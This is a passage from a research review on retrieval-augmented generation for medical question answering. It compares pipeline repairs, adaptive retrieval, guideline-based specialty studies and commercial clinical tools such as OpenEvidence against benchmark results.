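The largest reported gains are 12.0 points on MedMCQA, from 52.8% to 64.8%, and 8.2 points on MedXpertQA, from 13.6% to 21.8%. Plain retrieval with 32 passages accounts for 9.2 of the points on MedMCQA and 4.4 of those on MedXpertQA. The repairs added the remaining 2.8 and 3.8 points, which could be due to chance if the runs count as separate samples.

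MedQA gives better evidence for filtering passages and rewriting queries. Plain retrieval lowered Llama's score by 3.6 points, and adding both methods raised it by 10.4. Rewriting the query alone added 9.4 points, and filtering alone added 6.6. Failed search therefore seems to be the main problem on this exam, which fits its long patient descriptions, but distracting passages also matter. The two gains overlap, perhaps because a better search leaves less for the filter to remove.

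The repairs also made the choice of retriever less important. With 32 passages, plain retrieval on MedQA scored 63.6% with MedCPT, 64.8% with BM25 and 69.6% with Qwen3-Embedding. With both repairs, the scores rose to 74.0%, 74.4% and 76.0%, respectively.

GPT-4o gained less, rising by 3.4 points on MedMCQA and by 6.6 on MedXpertQA, from 28.8% to 35.4%. The evidence for these gains is weak (p = 0.013 and 0.027, respectively) because Kim and colleagues tested five question sets and reported the best of six passage counts for each. On MedQA, GPT-4o scored 92.2% without passages, and the full pipeline did not improve on that. With eight passages, plain retrieval lowered the score to 90.4%, and the full pipeline brought it back up to 91.8%.

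### Forty pipelines on one exam

*A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (Sultana, Moosa and colleagues, 2026) compared 40 configurations on all 1,273 MedQA questions. Textbooks were the only corpus. The models answering the questions were Med42, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 with medical training, and Gemma 3, a general model.

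In the full pipeline, the reader model first rewrites the question as a search query of up to 12 words. The system uses this query alongside the original question. For example, a long description of a boy whose asthma gets worse in spring becomes "allergic asthma pollen exposure Th2 IL-4 IgE class switching mediator". The question asks for a mediator, so the query already contains a guess at the answer. The retriever then finds up to 150 candidate passages, and a re-ranker, which reads the question and each passage together, selects the best six.

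| What Med42 did | No passages | Plain dense retrieval | Best full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 55.5% | 59.1% | 60.5% |
| Reasoned step by step first | 59.7% | 57.1% | 60.3% |

When Med42 answered directly, the full pipeline added 4.95 points, far more than chance would explain. When it reasoned first, plain retrieval lowered the score by 2.6 points, and the full pipeline ended only 0.6 points above the baseline (p = 0.68). The full pipeline apparently removed the harm caused by plain retrieval but didn't clearly improve on reasoning without retrieval. Reporting only the direct answers would have made retrieval look much more useful.

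Across matched configurations, re-ranking added an average of 1.35 points to accuracy and query rewriting added 0.91. The published results for all 40 configurations show that these gains differed between the reader models. Re-ranking added 2.3 points for Gemma 3 and 0.4 for Med42, while rewriting added 0.5 points for Gemma 3 and 1.4 for Med42. Merging BM25 with dense retrieval lowered accuracy by 1.85 points.

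Even how the books are divided seems to matter. Sultana and colleagues kept each passage within one section and ended it at a full stop. In preliminary tests with fixed-length pieces, retrieval did about as well as no retrieval.

### Searching more than once

For some questions, such as the one about the gene SOD1, the model must work out one fact before the retriever can find another. *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine with Iterative Follow-up Questions* (2024) introduced i-MedRAG for such cases. The model writes several queries, an ordinary RAG system answers each one, and the model uses those answers to write the next queries. After a set number of rounds, it answers the original question.

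*SEMA-RAG*, from May 2026, stops searching once the model judges the evidence sufficient. The same model plays three roles. It first extracts the question's purpose, the medical terms and any limiting conditions, such as pregnancy. It then searches, identifies the most important gap in the evidence and writes up to three queries to fill it, for at most two rounds. It then summarises the evidence in a report and uses the report to answer the question.

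One MedQA question describes a man who develops pneumonia on his seventh day in hospital after a stroke. A single search returned text about pneumonia caught outside hospital, and the model chose *Streptococcus pneumoniae*. *SEMA-RAG* recorded the seventh-day onset as a constraint, searched again for infections caught in hospital, and reached the correct answer, *Staphylococcus aureus*.

Its developers tested it with five reader models, using MedCPT to retrieve passages from textbooks and StatPearls. They also re-ran i-MedRAG and the single-search MedRAG. The table shows accuracy on MedQA, in percent.

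| Reader | No passages | MedRAG | i-MedRAG | SEMA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 77.5 | 77.1 | 74.8 | 90.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 77.9 | 81.5 | 81.8 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 76.9 | 81.5 | 77.4 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.1 | 83.2 | 77.7 | 90.4 |
| GLM-4.0-Flash | 50.4 | 60.9 | 53.6 | 63.8 |

Repeated searching alone is evidently not enough to improve scores. On the three exam sets, i-MedRAG scored lower than the single search in 12 of 15 comparisons. However, these figures come from the developers of a competing system, who may not have obtained i-MedRAG's best performance.

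*SEMA-RAG* had the highest score for every reader on MedQA. Across all five MIRAGE sets, it beat the best alternative for each reader by an average of 6.5 points. Some of the baselines look too low, though. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 41.3% on MedMCQA without passages, while the much older GPT-3.5 scored 55.3% in MIRAGE. Without Gemini, the average lead is 4.8 points.

The developers also tested the system with parts removed, using DeepSeek as the reader. With a single round of searching, it scored 83.6% on MedQA, about 6 points above the score without passages. Roughly half of the full system's 12.4-point gain therefore came from the structured query, the retrieved text and the extra steps of writing a report, rather than from searching again.

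The system can also stop too early. In a question about septic shock, it found evidence that the bacteria were Gram-negative, which ruled out two of the four options. It judged this sufficient and picked the wrong one of the remaining two.

### Using the model's confidence

A system that retrieved text only when the model was about to make a mistake would fix wrong answers without spoiling right ones, but it would need a way to predict those mistakes. In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, She, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model's confidence could predict them, measuring confidence mainly as the gap in probability between its first and second choices. They used Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters and sets of 500 questions each.

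AUROC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart.

| Question set | No passages | Always retrieving | Answers fixed | Answers broken | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 72.2% | 74.6% | 23 | 17 | 0.78 |
| MMLU-Pro | 80.8% | 79.4% | 11 | 13 | 0.89 |
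| MedXpertQA | 14.8% | 26.0% | 66 | 13 | 0.51 |

The model's confidence was informative on the two easier sets, where retrieval hardly mattered. On MedXpertQA, retrieval added 11.2 points, but confidence was useless and the best rule was to retrieve every time. Four other measures of uncertainty, including asking the model how sure it was, did no better. Five newer and much larger models showed a similar weakness. Their AUROC on MedXpertQA was 0.41 to 0.61 (0.5 is chance), although they answered 31% to 58% of the questions correctly without retrieval.

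This is one of the few medical studies to count how many answers retrieval fixed and how many it broke, although the counts don't quite match the accuracies. On MedXpertQA, retrieval fixed about 15% of the wrong answers and broke about 18% of the right ones. The score rose only because so few of the model's answers were right before retrieval. If those shares stayed the same, retrieval would lower the score of any model that started above about 47%.

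Always retrieving is safer, according to She and colleagues, when nobody knows how reliable the model's confidence is on the questions being asked. Their evidence is limited because the corpus was 10,000 documents from MedQA's training set, not medical literature. Always retrieving also lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, and in tests by Kim and colleagues it lowered GPT-4o's scores on the easier exams.

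A retrieval trigger can also depend on the subject of the question. *When Retrieval Helps* (2026) describes a system for mental-health questions that always retrieves text when a question concerns safety. For other questions, the system retrieves text only if scores for how much the question needs evidence exceed set thresholds.

### PULSE: retrieving at doubtful steps

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, look for mistakes in the model's internal values and check each reasoning step separately. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces a vector for every token. PULSE averages the vectors over a reasoning step to get one vector h(l) for each layer l. It then measures how much the vector turns and moves between neighbouring layers:

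turn(l) = angle between h(l) and h(l + 1) / angle between h(s) and h(e)

move(l) = |h(l + 1) − h(l)| / |h(e) − h(s)|

Here s and e are the first and last layers in the range that PULSE examines. The vectors tend to change more erratically in steps that contain a factual error. A small classifier uses these measurements to decide whether a step is doubtful. If it is, the system retrieves a passage and the model rewrites the step.

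On unseen MedMCQA questions with Qwen2.5 (7B), the classifier caught 86% of the steps with errors, but half of the steps it flagged had no errors.

In the main results, accuracy on MedMCQA rose from 57.0% to 81.7%. But the retrieved text consisted of factual statements that GPT-5.1 wrote after seeing the question, the correct answer and the model's reasoning. Zhao and colleagues removed statements that directly revealed the answer, but GPT-5.1 had still chosen the remaining facts knowing the answer, an advantage no real corpus has.

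These tests do show whether timing matters, because every method used the same statements. On 1,511 clinical cases from the medical journal *JAMA*, Qwen2.5 scored 50.3% without retrieval. Retrieving at random steps raised this to 55.3% (2.81 retrievals per question), and PULSE raised it to 58.8% (3.00 retrievals). About 5 points of PULSE's 8.5-point gain therefore came from having the statements, and 3.5 from choosing when to use them.

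Zhao and colleagues also ran two tests with public medical texts, both using Qwen2.5. They compared PULSE with IRCoT, which retrieves at every step, and SeaKR, which retrieves when repeated attempts produce very different internal values. Each cell gives accuracy and the average number of retrievals per question.

| Method | 500 *JAMA* cases, textbooks | 600 MedQA questions, StatPearls |
|---|---|---|
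| No retrieval | 51.4% (0) | 61.7% (0) |
| PULSE | 47.6% (2.25) | 63.5% (0.96) |
| IRCoT | 45.4% (3.85) | 61.3% (5.57) |
| SeaKR | 42.4% (3.43) | 61.3% (3.66) |

With the textbooks, every method did worse than no retrieval. PULSE's score fell the least, perhaps because it retrieved text least often. With StatPearls, PULSE skipped retrieval on 230 of the 600 questions and gained 1.8 points, or 11 questions, which is well within the margin of error for separate samples.

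Zhao and colleagues attribute the different outcomes largely to how well the corpus suited the questions. But the second test also used different questions, MedCPT instead of BM25, and a check that let through at most one directly relevant passage at a time. Any of these changes could have prevented the harm. IRCoT used the same check and still didn't improve on the baseline, so careful selection may be enough to prevent harm but not to make retrieval useful.

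### What the repairs cost

None of these studies gave the model without passages as many calls as the repaired system.

| System | Readers | Corpus | Model calls per question | Calls for the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, both repairs | Llama 3.1 (8B), GPT-4o | MedRAG's four sources and guidelines, pooled | 2, plus one filter call per passage | 1 |
| Sultana and colleagues, full pipeline | Med42, Gemma 3 | textbooks | 2, plus the re-ranker | 1 |
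| i-MedRAG, as re-run | five models | textbooks and StatPearls | 3.0 | 1 |
| *SEMA-RAG* | five models | textbooks and StatPearls | 4.8 | 1 |
| PULSE, second public test | Qwen2.5 (7B) | StatPearls | not published; 0.96 retrievals, each followed by a rewritten step | 1 |

The figure for i-MedRAG's model calls seems too low. The re-run made nine searches per question, and the original design uses a model call to answer each query. Adding three calls to write the queries and one for the final answer would bring the total to about 13 calls per question. The figure may include only the rounds, or the re-run may have used a simpler version.

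Calling a model more times can raise its score without any retrieved text. Voting over six prompts raised InstructGPT's score on MedQA, though not on MedMCQA. *SEMA-RAG* used about 19,500 tokens per MedQA question with DeepSeek, 27 times as many as the baseline. i-MedRAG used even more and scored lower, so the number of tokens alone can't explain SEMA-RAG's gain. A fairer baseline would let the model answer several times without passages, check its own reasoning and then decide.

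The study by Sultana and colleagues comes closest to a fair comparison, because its reasoning baseline was slower than its best pipeline. Med42 scored 59.7% when it reasoned through all the questions without passages, which took 3,154 seconds, and 60.5% when it answered them directly with the full pipeline, which took 844 seconds. For a small model, good retrieval may therefore be a faster way to reach similar accuracy, which matters to a clinic that runs its own hardware.

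### Wikipedia and medical literature

None of these studies tested the same fix separately on Wikipedia and on medical literature. Kim and colleagues searched Wikipedia only as part of a pooled corpus, and most of the others used textbooks or StatPearls. Wang and colleagues apparently applied rewriting and filtering only to textbooks.

At least one system uses such repairs with Wikipedia. *Ensemble multi-retrieval methodologies with reasoning model decision in multi-step biomedical QA* describes an entry for MedHopQA, a 2025 challenge with questions that take several steps to answer. A model expands each question into a short passage, a retriever uses that passage to search Wikipedia, and a re-ranker selects the best results. This shows that the method is practical with encyclopedia text, but not whether it works better or worse than with medical literature.

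No one has tested whether these methods would narrow or widen the gap between the two sources. Filtering might help more with Wikipedia, which has far more irrelevant pages to remove. But it might help less, because a filter can't add details that Wikipedia leaves out, such as a dosing interval.

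## Specialty studies with guidelines and new drug information

Filters and rewritten queries help a system find a few useful passages among millions. Many specialty teams avoid this search problem by giving a model only one or a few guidelines and asking questions that those documents answer. Some of these teams report gains of 20 percentage points or more, whereas retrieval barely changes scores on general medical exams.

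*Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models* (Patel, Khand and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies, 17 of which used retrieval alone. In one of them, from 2025, Alexandrou's team gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 a European guideline on acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and unstable angina). GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 71.1% to 92.1% and DeepSeek R1's from 78.9% to 94.7%. All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 38, so the test may have had only 38 questions. If so, DeepSeek R1 gained a net six correct answers, which is statistically significant in a paired test only if none of its right answers became wrong with the guideline.

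Tung, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Models*, compared junior clinicians with a system that used 239 pages of guidelines on a blood test for early prostate cancer. According to Patel and colleagues, the system's advice matched the guidelines in 95.5% of cases. The clinicians scored 62.3% from memory and 74.1% when they could consult the guidelines. These figures compare a model with people, so they don't show how much of the system's lead came from the documents.

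### One guideline and fifty questions

In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) tested each model with and without retrieved text to isolate its effect. The text came from a 156-page German guideline on oral cavity cancer, published in March 2021. Clinical experts and a medical informatician developed 50 questions, and two reviewers took the reference answers from the guideline. The retrieval system combined BM25 with dense retrieval, re-ranked the 20 best passages and gave the model five.

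Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, scored each answer for accuracy from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the reference answer. It wasn't told which model had written the answer or whether that model had received the guideline. It also flagged hallucinations, which here meant invented details or claims that contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge.

| Reader | Accuracy without guideline | With guideline | Change (95% interval) | Answers with a hallucination |
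|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | +0.94 (0.58 to 1.30) | 36% → 4% |
| Qwen3-Next (80B) | 3.52 | 4.38 | +0.86 (0.50 to 1.22) | 64% → 4% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 3.62 | 4.34 | +0.72 (0.36 to 1.08) | 58% → 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | +0.36 (−0.01 to 0.72) | 26% → 2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | +0.30 (−0.07 to 0.66) | 28% → 4% |

The accuracy gains of the three weaker models are larger than chance would explain, but those of DeepSeek and GPT-5 might not be. The stronger models had less room to improve, but that explains only part of the difference, because GPT-5 gained 37% of the points between its first score and the maximum, while Mistral gained 59%. Hallucinations fell sharply for all five models.

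Searching still introduced errors, even with a single document. When the researchers gave DeepSeek the correct section directly, its score rose to 4.96 and the hallucinations disappeared. *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, which used two German guidelines on neurovascular disease, suggests that longer prompts may make retrieval unnecessary when there are only a few documents.

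Three surgeons also rated the answers, and the average gain in their ratings was 0.61 points, close to the model judge's 0.64. Vollmer and colleagues had removed the citations to hide which answers came from a model with the guideline, but the surgeons guessed correctly 98.5% of the time. Their standards also seem to have changed, since one system with access to the guideline averaged 3.80 in a first round of ratings and 4.78 in a second.

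Vollmer and colleagues therefore gave the surgeons' ratings little weight. They warned that the model judge may share the same bias, since they had checked it against these surgeons. A preference for long answers can't explain the gain, because answers written with the guideline were shorter, averaging 264 words compared with 484 without it.

The fall in hallucinations depends on how one counts them. In the first round, the surgeons flagged only 1% to 10% of the answers that the four open models gave without the guideline, whereas the model judge flagged 26% to 64%. This may be partly because the judge counted any contradiction of the reference answer as a hallucination. For 17 of the 50 questions, the reference answer includes how strongly the German committee recommended a treatment or how good it considered the evidence. A model could therefore recommend the right treatment but be marked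 as hallucinating because it guessed the committee's grade wrong.

The gain was larger for questions taken even more directly from the text. Vollmer and colleagues selected 25 more questions from the guideline's recommendations, and the average improvement was 1.11 points. They acknowledge that a model would be expected to do better on questions about a guideline when its prompt includes that guideline.

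### Cardiology questions from a separate source

*Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* (Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues, 2026) is a fairer test of general usefulness because its questions come from a separate source. It used 449 multiple-choice questions that cardiologists study for their certification exam, and its retrieval collection contained 123 guideline and textbook documents. The study scored answers with an answer key instead of human raters. The questions are behind a paywall, so the models had probably not seen them in training.

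All 14 models improved with retrieval, nine of them by more than chance would explain. The last column below gives the minimum share of each model's wrong answers that became right with retrieval. This figure assumes that retrieval made no right answers wrong, so the true share may be higher.

| Reader | No passages | With passages | Gain | Minimum share of errors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.9% | 88.1% | 1.2 points | 9% |
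| GPT-4o | 80.9% | 84.9% | 4.0 | 21% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.6% | 86.0% | 9.4 | 40% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 73.7% | 78.0% | 4.3 | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 49.0% | 72.6% | 23.6 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 24.9% | 57.5% | 32.6 | 43% |

Llama's gain is misleading because much of it may have nothing to do with the content of the passages. Without passages, Llama tended to choose option A and scored about as well as random guessing among four options. The longer prompt stopped this tendency. Each model also rewrote the question as its own search query, so some may have received better passages than others.

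Retrieval seems to have turned some of GPT-4o's correct answers wrong, even though it raised the model's total score. Without passages, GPT-4o got 363 questions right and 86 wrong. With them, it got 18 more right. If retrieval had fixed 18 answers and broken none, a paired test would have given very strong evidence of a gain. But the paired test that Tarabanis and colleagues ran, which corrected for testing 14 models, showed no significant gain.

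That is possible only if a fair number of answers changed from right to wrong. Working backwards from the test, the passages must have spoiled at least about a dozen right answers (roughly 3%) and therefore fixed at least about 30 wrong ones (roughly 35%). Even a carefully chosen collection of guidelines and textbooks thus caused a fairly strong model to make new errors.

### Why exam scores can stay flat

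Several of the tests in this research used GPT-4o, so their results can be compared for the same model. The odds of a right answer are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. The odds ratio is the odds with retrieved passages divided by the odds without them, so a ratio of 1 means the passages had no effect.

| Questions | Tested by | No passages | With passages | Odds ratio | Minimum share of errors fixed |
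|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Li and Zhu | 93.1% | 92.5% | 0.9 | 0% |
| MedMCQA | Li and Zhu | 76.2% | 75.8% | 1.0 | 0% |
| MedQA | Li and Zhu | 86.5% | 89.3% | 1.3 | 21% |
| Cardiology certification | Tarabanis and colleagues | 80.9% | 84.9% | 1.3 | 21% |
| PubMedQA | Li and Zhu | 57.2% | 78.3% | 2.7 | 49% |
| Acute coronary syndrome guideline | Alexandrou | 71.1% | 92.1% | 4.7 | 73% |

The systems used different retrievers and prompts, so small differences mean little. But passages clearly helped most when the answer was in a particular document that the system could search, as with the guideline and the research papers behind PubMedQA. By this measure, passages helped no more on the cardiology questions than on MedQA, even though the collection for those questions covered only cardiology.

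One reason is that the search succeeds far more often. In the oral cancer study, the five passages included 92% of the guideline sections that the answers came from. When Kim and colleagues searched 55 million passages for questions from patients and exams, the results supported only a third of the essential statements. When the search covers a single guideline, even the irrelevant passages are about the same disease.

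The model is also less likely to know the answers to these questions already. Medical exams test established facts that appear in many books and websites, whereas a committee's exact threshold or grade may appear in only one document. For example, Patel and colleagues describe a trauma radiology system with a curated reading list. Its accuracy rose from 93% to 100% in diagnosis and from 48% to 87% in grading, which depends on published criteria that are hard to memorise but easy to look up.

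DeepSeek R1's results also fit this explanation. Patel and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason at length gain little or nothing from retrieval. DeepSeek R1, one such model, gained only 1.2 points on the cardiology certification questions, but in a study from their own review it gained 15.8 points on the acute coronary syndrome guideline. Strong reasoning may help a model work out an answer from general knowledge, but a model can't work out what a particular committee recommended by reasoning alone.

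Limiting the collection to one specialty isn't enough to make answers more accurate. In *Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation*, retrieval made answers about eye care less accurate. The collection contained only 24 guideline documents among tens of thousands of research abstracts, so a search was likely to return individual studies instead of settled recommendations.

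Patel and colleagues found other failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on 2,000 hospital cases without retrieval. In a German emergency department study, retrieval introduced formal errors into 23% of the answers, and doctors found a model without retrieval more useful. Retrieval made a small Llama model less accurate on sleep medicine cases until the researchers divided the source by its table of contents and combined word matching with dense retrieval.

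### When guidelines change

Retrieval is most justified when medicine has changed since the model was trained. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) collected 512 questions on which systematic reviews had reached a new conclusion. All eight models tested relied on outdated knowledge.

*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of sacituzumab govitecan, a drug the European Association of Urology used to recommend for some patients with advanced urothelial cancer, which usually starts in the bladder. The association removed the recommendation in 2025, after the drug's US approval for this cancer was withdrawn. A model trained on the earlier guideline could still recommend the drug and cite real trial evidence, which would make the error hard to notice.

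Supplying the new guideline corrects most of these errors, but not all. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 changes between successive editions of clinical guidelines. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the new edition, then asked for the current recommendation. GPT-5 judged whether each answer reflected the change, was clinically correct, and included everything important about the change, such as a new limit on which patients should have the treatment.

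| Reader | Reflected the change | Clinically correct | Included the full change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the 14 models, gave a clinically incorrect answer in about one case in twelve, even with the right guideline text in its prompt. It didn't have to find the guideline or work out which edition applied, so a complete RAG system would have more chances to make mistakes. Newer models may do better.

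Two clinicians checked 300 answers and found that 144 left out part of the guideline change. They considered 61 of those 144 clinically incorrect. GPT-5 also extracted and verified the guideline changes, so the benchmark may share its mistakes, but GPT-5's judgments of correctness matched the clinicians' in about 90% of cases.

Some of Qwen3's answers kept outdated advice from the old recommendation. Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence reduced the share of such answers from 5.9% to 4.3% and raised clinical correctness from 80.2% to 82.6%, but it did not significantly increase the share of answers that included the full change. A hospital would be wise to remove old editions from its collection rather than rely on an instruction to ignore them.

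These figures measure how well models use a new guideline, not how much it improves their answers. Some of the changes may have been in the models' training text. None of the studies here tests drugs approved after a model's training, where retrieval should help most. A model whose training text didn't cover a drug answers few questions about it correctly without retrieval, so in the formula for fixed and broken answers, a is close to zero and the net gain is close to f, the share of wrong answers fixed. This gain is possible only if the collection includes the new document.

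In *Improving Large Language Model Applications in the Medical and Nursing Domains*, Miao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 67 studies, 36 of which described ordinary text-based systems. Only two of the 36 used a collection that kept changing, with sources such as PubMed or live sensor data. The rest searched a fixed set of documents, which goes out of date just as a model's training data does.

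### Reviews and pooled results

The most-cited average comes from a meta-analysis by Liu, McCoy and Wright (2025) in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*. Vollmer and colleagues report its pooled odds ratio as 1.35 in favour of retrieval (95% interval 1.19 to 1.53). At that ratio, a model that gets 80% of questions right without retrieval would get about 84% right with it, or between 83% and 86% over the whole interval.

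That matches GPT-4o's gain on the cardiology certification questions almost exactly, but it is much too low for the acute coronary syndrome guideline and too high for MMLU. The interval reflects uncertainty about the average effect. It is a poor guide to the result in a particular hospital, which depends on the hospital's documents and the questions people ask.

Patel and colleagues did not pool the results because the studies differed too much in their tasks, models and measures. They rated 25 of their 35 studies at high risk of bias and only one at low risk, mainly because few researchers had tested their systems on outside data or reported their methods fully. Twenty-two were computer benchmarks without patients.

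Selective publication could inflate the average. A team that builds an assistant for its own specialty has more reason to publish a success than a failure, especially after a small test. Patel and colleagues did not formally assess this bias because no established method exists for studies of this type.

Pooled figures are also hard to interpret when the studies differ in design. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* combines 15 studies and reports that augmented systems ranked the correct disease first in 52.5% of cases, compared with 35.4% for models alone. But the augmented group includes fine-tuned and agent-based systems as well as those with retrieval, and the two groups were evaluated on different tests. The analysis has an I², a measure of inconsistency, of 99.6%, which means almost none of the variation between results is due to chance.

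The systems tend to be simpler than the one Vollmer and colleagues built. Of the 67 studies that Miao and colleagues reviewed, 33 used dense retrieval alone, 16 combined several search methods and six relied on word matching. About half processed the question before searching, for example by rewriting it or picking out medical terms. Thirty-nine of the studies were preprints, but excluding them did not substantially change the review's conclusions. Only one study focused on patient safety.

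Some reported improvements are mostly in how an answer looks or how easy it is to check. In *Development and Evaluation of an Augmented Artificial Intelligence Model for Urogynecology Queries*, retrieval raised the median quality score from 16 to 22. The rating for sources rose most, from 2 to 5, while accuracy rose from 3 to 4. The review *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* found only one study that used retrieval. In that study, retrieval made the answers more usable but no more accurate. Retrieval will raise a quality score that counts citations even when the medical advice is the same.

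### Guidelines and encyclopedia text

None of these studies compared guidelines with Wikipedia as separate sources for the same questions. Kim and colleagues searched both kinds of text, but in one pooled collection. Patel and colleagues concluded that small, carefully chosen collections work better than broad ones for questions about guidelines, but they were comparing studies that used different models and tests.

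Vollmer and colleagues have published their questions, reference answers and retrieval programs, so another team could easily replace the guideline with Wikipedia and leave everything else unchanged. Wikipedia might do nearly as well on risk factors for oral cancer, which many sources describe, but it would probably do much worse on the strength of the German committee's recommendations, which an encyclopedia is unlikely to include.

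## Clinical tools in use: accuracy, citations and effects on users

Hundreds of thousands of US clinicians now use commercial tools that search medical literature and answer with citations. The makers choose the collection, the search method and the model. Xiong and colleagues could change these one at a time in MedRAG, but outside researchers can't do that with commercial tools, so they test the answers and the cited sources.

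### What the tools search and who uses them

The best-studied tool is OpenEvidence. It uses RAG with a selected collection and cites its sources, according to *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of eleven early evaluations. Its co-founder Daniel Nadler has said the company uses only material it is free to use under copyright law. *OpenEvidence*, a product review, reports that this originally meant publications from US government agencies, such as the Food and Drug Administration. Licensing deals later added journals such as the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company added a feature that rates the quality of the literature with GRADE, a standard framework for judging medical evidence.

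UpToDate Expert AI answers from the articles of UpToDate, a reference work that physicians write and edit. It therefore relies more on summaries of accepted practice than OpenEvidence, which relies more on research papers. The two tools' sources differ much as StatPearls and PubMed do in MedRAG.

In October 2026, *JAMA* published the first large study of how clinicians use OpenEvidence, by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues. *When the answer will be there* (2026), Nonalgorithmic's essay on the study, reports that 952,008 US clinicians asked about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026, and that monthly users grew from 355 to 703,265. A third of the physicians' questions were about treatment and management, and fewer than one in seven were about diagnosis. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of the questions were outside the clinician's own field, where errors are harder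 to notice.

*OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary, reports that three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence and that *JAMA*'s publisher licenses content to the company. It also notes that most published evaluations test diagnosis or exam questions, so less is known about how reliable the answers are on treatments and doses. Use will probably keep growing. *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the company now offers hospitals free system-wide deployment connected to their electronic health records.

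### What Google's summaries draw on

The public is more likely to encounter retrieved text in a search engine. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic health conversations, for which physicians listed what a good answer should and shouldn't contain. For 96.4% of them, Google displayed an AI Overview, a summary that its Gemini model writes using retrieved web pages.

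Overviews with citations listed 8.5 sources on average but cited only 44.4% of the pages in Google's top five ordinary results. They favoured commercial health publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, while the ordinary results included more government sites and academic health systems. The cited pages scored slightly lower on four of six measures of credibility. The main results give no separate figure for Wikipedia.

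### Tests against general models

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, December 2025) compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,000 benchmark questions. The general models did better than the clinical tools. They also did better in the version that *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026, which used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

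The benchmark questions came from MedQA and HealthBench, and a panel of three AI models assessed the answers. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that peer reviewers objected that the general models may have seen the benchmark answers in training. The researchers then added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three physicians from a group of twelve rated each answer for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which system had written it.

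Both makers rejected the results. OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the paper, citing the possible contamination and an undisclosed conflict of interest. It claimed the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and that it had refused. The senior author, Eric Oermann, stood by the study and said the team had disclosed its interests as the journal required. UpToDate objected that outsiders couldn't reproduce the small sample of real questions because the researchers had published only examples.

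A second test, also from June 2026, had the opposite result. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence. They showed 149 physicians pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties and asked which was better in five respects. The score for each system is

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

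OpenEvidence, for example, won 45% of the accuracy comparisons against GPT-5.5, lost 15% and tied the rest, a win difference of 30 points. The table shows each system's average win difference against the other three, in percentage points.

| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

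Feng and colleagues are not affiliated with OpenEvidence, but the company ran the survey. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% of them completed the evaluation. About half of the raters already had an account, and OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among those who didn't.

OpenEvidence's largest lead, 38.8 points, was for source quality. In this main analysis, however, physicians saw the answers without their citations, so they could judge the sources only by how the text described them, for instance by whether it named a guideline. Results were similar in a smaller group who saw the citations. Physicians barely agreed on which answer was easier to verify (kappa 0.09, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

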